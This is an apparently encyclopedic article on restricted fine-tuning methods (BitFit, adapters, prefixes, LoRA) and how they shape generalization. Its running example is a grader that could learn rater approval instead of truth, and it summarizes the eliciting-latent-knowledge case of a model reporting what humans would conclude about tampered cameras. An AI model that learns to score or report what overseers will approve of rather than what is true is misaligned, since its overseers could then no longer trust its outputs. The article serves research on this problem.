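# Restricting which parameters are trained, and how fine-tuned models generalize

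## Fine-tuning and the choice of which parameters may change

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on a few thousand discharge letters to get a model that drafts such letters well, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building one from scratch. By default, fine-tuning can change all of the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. Developers often restrict training to parameters of one kind, to those in the part of the model nearest its output, or to those in a small module that they add. They do this mostly to save memory, but some also hope that it will help the model learn the intended behavior rather than another that fits the examples equally well.

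### What training changes

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them, arranged in layers, and each layer takes in the output of the one before. Most of the arithmetic inside a layer has the form Wx + b, where x is the incoming list of numbers, W is a matrix of weights, and b is a bias term, a learned constant that does not depend on x.

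Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs match the examples. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little, and a gradient step moves the parameter slightly the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇J(θ_old)

where θ stands for the parameters, J for the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning is a run of such steps that starts from the values the original training (pretraining) left behind. To freeze a parameter is simply to skip its update. The parameters that do receive updates make up the trainable region, and when that region is the whole model the procedure is full fine-tuning.

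Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector, compares queries with keys, and passes to each token the values of the tokens whose keys best match its query. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, using a linear map to a wider vector, a nonlinear function, and a linear map back to the original width. After the last layer, an output layer turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary.

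BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, has bias terms in the query, key and value maps, the feed-forward maps and the normalization steps of every layer (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021, *BitFit*). Training only the biases therefore changes a small share of the parameters in every layer. If a developer instead trains only the later layers, those nearest the output, the vector that reaches the lowest trainable layer is guaranteed to be the same after fine-tuning as before, for any input. Bias-only training has no such guarantee, because changing a bias in layer 1 changes what every later layer receives.

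The rest of this section uses one example. A developer wants a grader, a model that reads a question and an answer and returns a single score, high if the answer is true and low if it is false. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes building one by replacing a trained transformer's output layer with a head that produces one number. Labeling answers as true or false is harder, so a human rater reads several thousand answers and approves or rejects each. The developer picks questions the rater knows well, and the rater approves every true answer in this set and rejects every false one.

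### Many models fit the same examples

Two very different graders now fit the training data perfectly. One scores answers by whether they are true, and the other by whether the rater would approve. A test set made in the same way wouldn't distinguish them either. They give different scores only on questions where a fluent but false answer would fool the rater, which are the questions the developer most wants a grader for.

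Suppose, as a toy example, that the frozen part of the network already computes two numbers for each answer: t, which is 1 if the answer is true and 0 otherwise, and a, which is 1 if the rater would approve and 0 otherwise. The score is w₁t + w₂a, both weights start at zero, and the target is 1 for approved answers and 0 for rejected ones. Since t equals a on every training example, training can enforce only w₁ + w₂ = 1. A convincing falsehood has t = 0 and a = 1, so its score is w₂, which the training data don't determine. Plain gradient descent on both weights ends at one half each, because the two weights receive identical gradients. Training only w₁ leaves w₂ at zero, so the falsehood scores 0, while training only w₂ gives it a score of 1. All three cases fit the training data perfectly, so the choice of which weights to train determines how the grader scores the falsehood, but real networks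 have no parameter labeled as the one for truth.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which is exactly what the toy grader is. They argue that a procedure that responds only to performance on such data returns an arbitrary one of these predictors, even when one of them has learned the right thing. They recommend using stress tests, inputs designed to make the predictors disagree, to find out which one the procedure returned.

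Random choices in fine-tuning can greatly change how a model generalizes. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same dataset, with all parameters trainable. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the small classifier on top and in the order of the examples. On new examples from the same source (in-distribution), every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences built to defeat a shortcut, the rule that a sentence follows from any other that contains all its words. This shortcut is a spurious feature, meaning that it mostly goes with the right answer in the training data but fails in general. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains all the words of "the lawyer visited the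 doctor" but does not imply it. On such subject-object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the runs that had learned some syntax and the runs that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss surface, which is the loss plotted over all parameter settings. The differences between these runs were therefore more than small variations around a single solution.

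The same is true of reward models, whose scores are used to steer another model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed and five fine-tuning runs on each. In-distribution accuracy barely varied, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate outputs, their choices differed more than half the time on both the summarization and the dialogue task. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often. The pretrained network therefore partly determines what the preference data leave open, which is relevant to methods that freeze most of that network.

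A tie between "true" and "approved" is in one respect an easier problem, because the intended grader is among those that fit the training data best, and the only difficulty is how to get it. If the rater had approved even a few falsehoods in the training set, the approval grader would fit the data strictly better than the truthful one, and training would push towards it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such structural conflicts from underspecification. Their example of a structural conflict is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried real information about the label, so the most accurate predictor on that data had to use it.

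With an ordinary grader, one could wait for a better-informed rater. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers a case where that may not help. A model predicts what cameras will show if a given plan goes ahead, but some plans tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine while the reality is a disaster. The model may have the information to tell the footage from the reality, but the human judge sees only the footage. Suppose the model is then trained to answer questions, with human answers on easy cases as the labels. It can fit those labels perfectly by reporting what is going on or by reporting what a human would conclude, the same two solutions as before.

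McCoy and colleagues suggested that reducing the variation between runs may require models with stronger inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions over others. Limiting which parameters can change is one such bias, and it is very easy to impose.

### Fixed-region selection and its alternatives

Fixed-region selection means choosing the trainable region before training, by type or position, without consulting the task's data. "Only the bias terms", "only the last four layers" and "only an adapter, a small new module inserted into each layer" are all fixed regions. In the notation of Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, training solves

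minimize J(θ₁, …, θₙ) over θᵢ for i in S, with every other θᵢ held at its pretrained value.

They apply this to blocks of layers, but S can be any set of parameters. In fixed-region selection, S is the same whether the examples are medical letters or graded answers. BitFit has this property, which Ben-Zaken and colleagues list among the method's advantages. They contrast BitFit with Diff-Pruning, which learns a separate sparse set of changes for each task.

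Diff-Pruning is one of a family of methods that use the task's data to choose which parameters change. Lee and colleagues also test rules that select layers by the size of their gradients relative to their weights. Other methods score the parts of an update by importance and concentrate capacity where the scores are high; *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Trying every block in turn and keeping whichever does best on held-out task data also uses the data to choose, even if a person makes the final choice.

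This difference matters for the grader because the training loss does not separate truth from approval. A large gradient marks a parameter that would lower that loss quickly, so if approval is easier to read from the network's internal vectors, a gradient rule will tend to select the parameters that detect approval. A fixed region avoids this circularity but relies on an assumption from outside the data, which may be wrong. In the toy grader, freezing w₁ and freezing w₂ both counted as fixing a region, so the decision to fix a region did not settle which weight to freeze.

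A developer can also leave every parameter trainable and change the data. Adding a few hundred answers that fooled the rater, with their labels corrected after a careful check, would break the tie. In the toy grader, one such answer would be enough, since it adds the missing equation w₂ = 0. This is the most dependable remedy when available, but it requires somebody who can tell that those answers are false, and in the camera case nobody may be able to.

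Developers can also change the loss. When they use a grader's scores to train a language model, they typically add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from their starting point. This penalty limits how much the model's outputs change, but not which parameters change. Restricting training to a fixed set of parameters doesn't limit the change in outputs, because even a single bias vector can alter them a great deal if it moves far enough. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty can curb exploitation of a grader's errors but doesn't correct them.

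### From frozen image features to gradual unfreezing

Training only part of a network began in image recognition, where researchers worried about overfitting, in which a large network trained on few examples memorizes them and does badly on new ones. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and froze all of it. They used the activations of a late hidden layer to describe each new image, and trained only a linear classifier on them, a method now called a linear probe. With 30 training images per category on Caltech-101, an older object-recognition benchmark, it reached 86.9% accuracy, 2.6 points above the best earlier system, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features. When they plotted the activations, images of related things clustered together in a late layer but not in the first,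 which fitted the common belief that early layers represent low-level patterns and late ones represent meaning.

The evidence for that belief had been mostly visual. Networks trained on photographs almost always develop first-layer detectors for oriented edges (Gabor filters) and blobs of colour, whatever the dataset and even with quite different training objectives. The last layer has one output per category, so it must be specific to its task. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how general the layers in between are. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories randomly into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, randomly initialized the layers above and trained those on B. If the resulting network performed as well on B as one trained on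 B from the start, the first n layers were general, at least for these two tasks.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, but accuracy fell noticeably from layer 4 upward, only partly because the features were too specialized. Yosinski and colleagues also ran a control in which the frozen layers came from the B network itself and the upper layers were retrained on the same task. The control lost accuracy too, most at layers 4 and 5, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training and retraining the upper layers alone did not restore this arrangement. Specialization was the main cause of the loss only at layers 6 and 7. The loss also depended on the tasks. By the last transferred layer, the drop was 8% for random halves but 25% when one half held man-made objects and the other natural ones.

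This result is usually cited to justify training the later layers and freezing the early ones, but it supports less than people sometimes conclude from it. The upper layers restarted from random values, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a language model starts them from pretrained ones. The best networks in the study had no frozen layers. Copying layers from A and then training the whole network on B beat training on B from scratch by 1.6% on average. Every score measured accuracy on new images from the same source as the training images. Yosinski and colleagues tested whether frozen features are good enough for a new task, but they did not test which of two equally good lessons a network learns when those features stay frozen.

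Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, carried the idea over to language. Their model was a three-layer recurrent network, a design that reads text one token at a time and that transformers have since displaced. They pretrained it on Wikipedia articles, fine-tuned it on text from the target task, and then added a classifier, which they trained by gradual unfreezing. Only the last layer trains for the first pass through the data, then the next layer down joins it, and so on until everything is trainable. They cite Yosinski and colleagues for the order, on the grounds that the last layer holds the least general knowledge. Unfreezing everything at once, they warned, risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what pretraining had taught. Their comparison gives validation error in percent on film reviews (IMDb), question types (TREC-6) and news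 topics (AG):

| What trains when the classifier is fitted | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers from the start | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Last layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| Gradual unfreezing alone | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Gradual unfreezing, per-layer learning rates and a warm-up-then-decay schedule | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Gradual unfreezing alone gained half a point on one task and nothing on the other two. Most of the improvement came when the learning-rate rules were added, and per-layer learning rates also helped full fine-tuning. Training only the last layer was much worse on two of the three tasks, and Howard and Ruder report that it could never reduce the training error to zero. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reported that gradual unfreezing made a transformer slightly worse on every task in the comparison,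 though it sped up fine-tuning somewhat and might have worked better with a better-tuned schedule.

Gradual unfreezing eventually trains every layer, so it does not restrict training to a fixed region of the network. But it helped establish the view, among people who fine-tune language models, that early layers are general and late layers are specific. Lee and colleagues have since found image tasks on which the opposite approach, training the first layers and freezing the rest, works best.

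### Three aims that are easy to run together

Saving memory is the least controversial reason to restrict training. Common optimizers keep running statistics for every trainable parameter but none for frozen ones, and He and colleagues identify storing these statistics as the main reason full fine-tuning of a large model needs so much GPU memory. Restricting training also saves storage, because a developer with fifty tasks can keep one copy of the big model and fifty small files of changes. Ben-Zaken and colleagues even consider hardware with most of the network wired in permanently. Methods that train a small share of existing parameters, or a small number of added ones, are collectively called parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), after this aim.

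Keeping old abilities is a separate issue from performing well on the new task. A grader trained on English answers could forget how to read French even if it grades English well. He et al. cite several studies in which LoRA, a PEFT method that learns the change to each frozen weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Howard and Ruder's evidence is more indirect. They inferred forgetting because error on the new task fell and then rose again during full fine-tuning, but ordinary overfitting would also produce this pattern.

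Steering what the model learns is the most ambitious of the three aims, and the only one that depends on a claim about how supervision (the labels, demonstrations, preferences or rewards that a model trains on) generalizes. The claim is that, among all the models that fit the rater's verdicts, training is more likely to produce the truthful grader if only some parameters can change. Success at the other two aims is not evidence for this claim. A grader could fit its changes into a few megabytes, keep all its French, and still score every answer by how much the rater would like it.

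"Generalization" here can mean performing well on new examples from the same source as the training data, or behaving as intended on examples that differ from it. Ben-Zaken and colleagues report that bias-only training leaves a smaller gap between training and test error than full fine-tuning does. This is an advantage in the first sense only, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, where the truthful grader and the approval grader get identical marks.

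Ben-Zaken and colleagues take the success of bias-only training as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly exposes knowledge the model already has, rather than teaching it much that is new. If so, a pretrained model might already represent whether a statement is true, and a small change to its parameters might be enough to make the score depend on that. But a model trained on human writing has presumably also learned a good deal about what people find convincing, and a small change could just as easily make the score depend on that instead. Telling which has happened requires false answers that the rater would approve, and someone who knows they are false.

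## How each method restricts the update

Write θ₀ for a model's pretrained parameters and φ for the numbers that fine-tuning may change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, describe fine-tuning in a form general enough to cover most restrictions:

θ = θ₀ + Δ(φ)

Δ is a rule, fixed before training, that turns φ into a change to the original parameters. In full fine-tuning, φ has one entry per parameter, and Δ can produce any change. The simplest restriction sets Δ(φ) = m ⊙ φ, where ⊙ is entrywise multiplication and the mask m is 1 for each parameter in the trainable region and 0 for the others. Bias-only training and training only the last four layers both select existing parameters this way and differ only in the mask.

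Other methods add new parameters to the pretrained network. *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library for such methods, defines the trained parameters as either new ones or a subset of the old ones. Adding new parameters φ changes the form of the function from f(x; θ₀) to f(x; θ₀, φ). Developers often choose initial values of φ that make the two functions equal or nearly equal, so that training starts from the pretrained model's behavior.

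Whether a developer can select existing parameters to train or has to add new ones depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and about 8.03 billion parameters. Like many current models, it has no bias terms in its attention or feed-forward maps, and its normalization steps only rescale, without adding a bias. A mask for bias terms would therefore select nothing, so a developer who wants to restrict training to bias terms has to add them as new vectors.

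### Bias terms, steering vectors and normalization

BitFit freezes every W in BERT and learns a separate δ for each map, so Wx + b becomes Wx + b + δ. Each δ shifts the map's output by the same amount for every token in every input. The rest of the network can turn this shift into different effects on different inputs.

A hidden unit in the feed-forward part might compute max(0, u + b), where b is the bias and u is 1 for answers that cite a source and −1 for answers that don't. With b = 0, the unit outputs 1 for answers with a citation and 0 for the rest. Lowering b to −1 makes the output 0 for all of them, so the model can no longer use this unit to respond to citations. Training could also raise the bias of a unit that always output 0 after pretraining, and the model would start to respond to a property it had ignored.

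Biases in the attention part can also have input-dependent effects. The attention score between tokens i and j depends on the product qᵢ·kⱼ of a query and a key. Adding a vector δ to every query adds δ·kⱼ to the score, which moves attention towards tokens whose keys point in the direction of δ. Adding δ to every key instead adds qᵢ·δ, which is the same for every j. Attention weights depend only on the differences between the scores for different j, so in BERT this addition cancels. Ben-Zaken and colleagues measured no change in the key biases after training.

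Williams and Ryoo (2024) showed in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* that feedforward networks with random, frozen weights can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs when only the biases are trained. This is plausible because a very negative bias switches off a unit, so the biases in a wide enough random network can switch off most units and leave a smaller network that happens to have useful weights. The theorem shows that suitable biases exist if the network has enough units, but gradient descent might not find them, and a given pretrained transformer might not have enough units. Still, the result rules out the argument that constant offsets are too simple for a model to learn anything that depends on the input by training them alone.

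BitFit also trains the task's classifier, the linear layer on top. For a grader, this is a head that computes the score w·h + c from the answer's final vector h. Training only w and c gives a linear probe, which can use whichever direction in h best fits the rater's verdicts. If a grader trained with BitFit scores answers by approval, the cause may therefore be the head rather than the biases. A bias δ added directly to h can't be the cause, because it adds the same amount, w·δ, to every score and doesn't change the ranking of answers.

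For models without biases, the usual substitute is a steering vector. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and three other models and added one learned vector to the residual stream at the end of every layer ℓ:

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + s_ℓ

For Llama-3.1-8B this means 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 trained numbers, about 0.0016% of the model. Adding s_ℓ has the same effect as giving the last feed-forward map of layer ℓ a bias term. Query biases and hidden-unit biases have no direct counterpart, but the shift in the residual stream reaches the queries and hidden units of all later layers. (Researchers also use the term "steering vector" for vectors they compute from the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts, with no gradient descent.)

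Sinii and colleagues interpret their results under the working assumption that such a vector can only amplify features the network already contains. This may well be true in practice, but the method doesn't guarantee it, because later layers process the shifted activations nonlinearly. They acknowledge that a vector can favor certain words at the layer where it is added but have a different effect after later layers transform it.

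Normalization parameters are about as few as biases but act differently. In BERT, a normalization step outputs g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x. A change to the gain g multiplies each coordinate, so its effect depends on the input from the start. This is equivalent to rescaling the columns of the next weight matrix. The normalization steps in Llama-3.1-8B have no b, only gains, which total 266,240. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) trained only BERT's normalization parameters, about 40,000 numbers, as a baseline for their own method. Performance fell by about 4% on MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another. According to *PREFACE* (2026), a later method called IA3 learns vectors that rescale other inner activations too.

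### The later layers, or only the output layer

Training the last k layers splits the network into a frozen function H, which produces one vector per token, and a trainable function F on top:

f(x) = F_φ(H(x))

If two inputs produce identical vectors under H, they get the same output whatever φ is. Exact ties are rare, so in practice the limit usually depends on how much computation remains to be done above the split. Suppose the model must grade an answer by recalling when a treaty was signed and comparing that date with the one in the answer. If the lower layers make the comparison and the result is still available at the split, the trained layers can base the score on it. If the lower layers never make the comparison, the trained layers have to make it from whatever information reaches them, and there may be too few of them to do so. The trained layers can still compute quite a lot, because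 each has its own attention and feed-forward parts.

Training only the output layer removes this freedom. The score is then a fixed weighted sum of the entries of the final vector, as in the toy grader with its two weights. A grader built on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 such weights. If the developer keeps the original output layer, which produces one score for each of the 128,256 vocabulary tokens, there are 525 million weights to train.

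Freezing the lower layers also saves computation that bias-only training cannot. Training needs no gradients below the split, and a developer can compute the frozen layers' output, H(x), once for each example and store it. Bias-only training has to pass gradients back through the whole network to update the first layer's biases, even though there are only a few of them.

Houlsby and colleagues varied how many of BERT's top layers were trained. On MNLI, training only the top layer, about 9 million parameters, gave 77.8% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for full fine-tuning. On 17 other text-classification tasks, training only the top layers averaged 74.0%, slightly above the 73.7% for full fine-tuning. But for these tasks they used validation data to choose the number of layers for each task, rather than fixing it in advance, and the chosen layers held more than half of the network's parameters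 on average. Some of the tasks also had very small datasets, on which full fine-tuning can overfit.

### Adapters

Houlsby and colleagues designed their adapters for text transformers. If h is the output of an attention or feed-forward part, the adapter changes it before the network adds it to the residual stream:

h ← h + U·σ(Dh + b₁) + b₂

The matrix D compresses the d entries of h to a much smaller number m, σ is a nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to d entries. Each adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in each layer and also trained the normalization parameters and the classifier. They initialized the adapters' weights near zero, so that h at first passed through almost unchanged, and found that training could fail when the initial weights were too large.

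An adapter can add a vector that depends on the input, without help from later layers. But this vector depends on h only through m numbers, and apart from the constant b₂ it is a linear combination of the m columns of U. With m = 0, the adapter adds only b₂, a learned constant vector. A larger m lets it add different vectors for different inputs.

On GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, the larger version of BERT averaged 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning, though adapters trained only 3.6% as many parameters per task. Houlsby and colleagues then removed trained adapters without retraining. Removing those in any single layer reduced performance by at most 2%. On MNLI, removing all of them reduced accuracy to 37%, the score for always giving the most common answer, but removing those in the lowest five layers had almost no effect. Every layer was free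 to change, but the changes this task depended on were mostly in the upper layers, so training can leave much of the trainable region unused.

Because the original weights never change, Houlsby and colleagues say the system has perfect memory of earlier tasks. This is true in that a developer can always remove an adapter and get the old model back. But while the adapter is in place, it affects every later computation. A grading model with an adapter trained on English answers could grade French answers badly until someone removed the adapter.

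Adapters also slow the model down, because they run in sequence with the layers around them. Hu and colleagues timed the 2019 model GPT-2 medium on single short inputs and found that one adapter design raised the time per pass from 19.8 milliseconds to 23.9, and another raised it to 25.8. With large batches of longer inputs, the increase was only 2% to 3%.

### Prefixes and soft prompts

A developer can also leave every layer as it is and give the model extra context to attend to. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adds a few positions that correspond to no words in front of the input. Their keys and values at every layer are trainable parameters, and later tokens can attend to them as they would to real text. Li and Liang found training these parameters directly unstable, so they used a large feedforward network to generate them from a smaller matrix during training, then kept only the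 prefix.

What a prefix can change within one attention step follows from the way attention divides a total weight of 1 among positions. Let oᵢ be what token i would have received without the prefix, vₚ the value at prefix position p, and αᵢₚ the weight that this position receives. Then token i receives

(1 − Σₚ αᵢₚ)·oᵢ + Σₚ αᵢₚ·vₚ

The prefix takes the same share of attention weight from every real token, so the real tokens' weights relative to each other don't change. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes the effect as reweighting the original output and adding bias vectors that depend on the query. A prefix thus resembles a set of steering vectors whose strength varies from token to token. When the input is long compared with the prefix, the attention weights on the prefix, αᵢₚ, tend to be small and the prefix has little effect. The real tokens' relative weights can still change in later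 layers, because those layers receive vectors that the prefix has already altered.

Prompt tuning trains even fewer parameters. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) added trainable vectors only at the input, where word embeddings would normally go, and kept the rest of the network frozen. For the largest version of T5, Google's text-to-text model with 11 billion parameters, five such vectors contain 20,480 parameters. On a harder successor to GLUE, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning at this size but fell short in smaller models. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) likewise concludes that soft prompts suit larger models, and notes that they add computation at inference because the model has more positions to process.

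Li and Liang point out that trainable embeddings are strictly more expressive than a written prompt, because training could choose the embedding of any word. A developer could write "Is this answer true?" in front of each answer, or "Would a typical reader believe this answer?", and a capable model would probably respond to the two differently. A soft prompt of the same length could reproduce either one. There is therefore no reason to think that training only a few tens of thousands of numbers at the input rules out the approval grader. Inspecting the learned prompt may not reveal which grader training has produced. Lester and colleagues found that prompts initialized from the names of the task's labels often stayed close to those names, but they could not otherwise interpret the learned prompts.

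### LoRA

Hu and colleagues designed LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, to avoid the delay that adapters cause and the input length that prefixes use up. With W₀ as the frozen matrix and B and A as the two thin ones, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + sBA, with s = α/r

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows of length k and B has r columns of length d. The rank r is usually small, and α is a constant that the developer sets. A starts at random values and B at zero, so the model begins exactly where pretraining left it. If aᵢ is the i-th row of A and bᵢ the i-th column of B, the layer's output becomes

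Wx = W₀x + s·Σᵢ (aᵢ·x) bᵢ

Each of the r terms adds a multiple of bᵢ to the output, in proportion to aᵢ·x, which is how far the input x points along aᵢ. If x is at right angles to every aᵢ, the output doesn't change. If aᵢ·x is about the same for all inputs, the term acts as a steering vector, which is why Sinii and colleagues say that LoRA may be viewed as "adaptive steering vectors".

LoRA is also closely related to the adapter. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) describes adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA as adding a learned vector Δh to a hidden vector h. LoRA's version is an adapter without the nonlinear function and biases, placed beside a weight matrix instead of after it. Because there is no nonlinear function, the developer can merge the update into the model by computing W₀ + sBA once and storing the result in place of W₀. The model then runs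 at its original speed, and subtracting sBA recovers W₀.

A low-rank update can change many weights when merged, even if it has few trained numbers. A rank-4 update to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 2 × 4 × 4,096 = 32,768 trained numbers but can alter all 16.8 million entries. The update must have rank at most four, which restricts the pattern of changes across the matrix. A mask instead limits which entries change and lets those entries take any values.

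The rank of a LoRA update does not limit its size. Hu and colleagues measured a rank-4 update to a query matrix in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The update had a norm of 6.91 and the whole pretrained matrix had a norm of 61.95, so a change in only four directions was about a ninth the size of the entire matrix. The pretrained matrix's component in those four directions had a norm of only 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions. In this case, LoRA seems to have found directions that were weakly present in the pretrained matrix and amplified them about twentyfold.

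The developer decides in advance which matrices receive an update and at what rank, but the directions aᵢ and bᵢ come from training. The starting values of A also matter at the first step. The gradient for A is proportional to B, which starts at zero, so only B changes, and its gradient is the full matrix's gradient projected onto the random rows of A. This is why He and colleagues describe LoRA as a gradient compressor. Later steps change A as well, and the data then appear to determine at least the main directions. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 at rank 8 and again at rank 64, the strongest directions in the two runs overlapped heavily, while most of the others did not. Runs that differed only in their random seed also shared several directions.

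This weakens one advantage of fixing the region, because the training loss still determines the directions within each matrix. If approval is easier than truth to read from the incoming vectors, training will tend to turn the aᵢ towards approval. A steering vector's direction is also learned, but it only determines what the vector adds. It can't make the addition depend on the input, although later layers may respond to the shift differently for different inputs.

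The choice of matrices can matter more than the rank. On WikiSQL, a task of turning questions into database queries, Hu and colleagues reached 70.0% accuracy by adapting only GPT-3's query matrices at rank 64. They reached 73.4% by adapting both the query and value matrices at rank 1, with far fewer trained parameters. They did not expect such low ranks to work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language absent from pretraining. Applying LoRA to every matrix at full rank and training the biases too is roughly equivalent to full fine-tuning.

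With 4.7 million parameters trained by LoRA, GPT-3 came within half a point of full fine-tuning on WikiSQL. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. These original results made LoRA popular quickly, and dozens of variants followed. DoRA trains the length of each matrix row separately from its direction. PiSSA initializes A and B from the strongest components of W₀ instead of setting A to random values and B to zero. OFT multiplies W₀ by a nearly orthogonal matrix instead of adding to it.

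These formulas can make the methods look more different than they are. OFT was designed to preserve the singular values of W₀, the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, found that LoRA barely changes these values either, although its formula allows larger changes. In more than 3,000 experiments on LoRA and 20 of its variants, He et al. found that ordinary LoRA with a well-chosen learning rate matched or beat most of the variants.

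Many published rankings of these methods rest on weak comparisons. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced PEFT methods. Only seven clearly documented testing at least three learning rates for each method and choosing between them on separate validation data. Only nine reported repeated training runs for both the new method and its main baseline, along with the uncertainty across runs.

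### Counting parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model

Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has query and attention-output matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, key and value matrices of 1,024 × 4,096, and three feed-forward matrices of 14,336 × 4,096. The key and value matrices are smaller because several attention heads share them. Including the two normalization gains, each layer has 218,112,000 parameters. The table gives the number of trained parameters for typical settings of each method. A grader would need another 4,096 for its scoring head, except in the head-only row, which already counts them.

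| What trains | Trained numbers | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bias terms | 0 | 0 |
| Scoring head only | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| Soft prompt of 5 vectors | 20,480 | 0.0003% |
| Rank-4 LoRA on one query matrix | 32,768 | 0.0004% |
| One steering vector per layer | 131,072 | 0.0016% |
| Normalization gains | 266,240 | 0.0033% |
| Prefix of 10 positions at every layer | 655,360 | 0.008% |
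| Rank-4 LoRA on all query and value matrices | 1,703,936 | 0.02% |
| Rank-4 LoRA on every matrix in every layer | 10,485,760 | 0.13% |
| Two adapters per layer, m = 64 | 33,820,672 | 0.42% |
| Output layer over the vocabulary | 525,336,576 | 6.5% |
| Last four layers | 872,448,000 | 10.9% |

These counts are a fair guide to storage and optimizer memory, but a poor guide to how much the model's behavior can change. The last four layers have more than 6,600 times as many parameters as the 32 steering vectors, but training them affects the computation only in those four layers, while the steering vectors can affect it in every layer after the first. Adding more parameters of the same kind doesn't always help. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy dropped significantly when they used more than 256 soft-prompt vectors, or more than 32 trained positions at every layer. They suspected that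 so many artificial positions make the model's input too different from its pretraining data.

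## What theory says about a restricted update

### A model with five parameters

Two trainable regions of the same size can lead training to opposite lessons from the same data. The following example is illustrative, not a model of any real network, and is small enough to work out by hand. It extends the toy grader by splitting each of the two weights into a product, as in a network with two layers, and adding a constant:

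f(t, a) = v_t·b_t·t + v_a·b_a·a + c

As before, t is 1 if an answer is true and a is 1 if the rater would approve it. The first-layer weights b set how strongly the network represents each property, and the output weights v set how much the score depends on each representation. Suppose pretraining left b = (2, 1), v = (1, 2) and c = 0. An answer that is both true and approved then scores 1·2 + 2·1 = 4, and an answer with either property alone scores 2.

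The model is trained on one example, a true and approved answer with a target score of 9. The loss is the squared error, (f − 9)², where f is the model's score for that answer. Its derivative with respect to any parameter is 2(f − 9) times the derivative of f, so each trainable parameter moves in proportion to its effect on the score.

If only v is trained, the derivative of f with respect to v stays at (b_t, b_a) = (2, 1), because b doesn't change. Training therefore moves v from (1, 2) along the straight line (1 + 2s, 2 + s), with s growing from zero. The example's score is 2(1 + 2s) + 1(2 + s) = 4 + 5s, which reaches 9 at s = 1. At that point v = (3, 3), so an answer that is true but unapproved scores 3·2 = 6, and one that is approved but untrue scores 3·1 = 3.

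If we train only b, the derivative is (v_t, v_a) = (1, 2), and b moves from (2, 1) to (2 + s, 1 + 2s). The example's score is again 4 + 5s, and training ends at b = (3, 3). The true but unapproved answer then scores 1·3 = 3, and the approved but untrue one scores 2·3 = 6.

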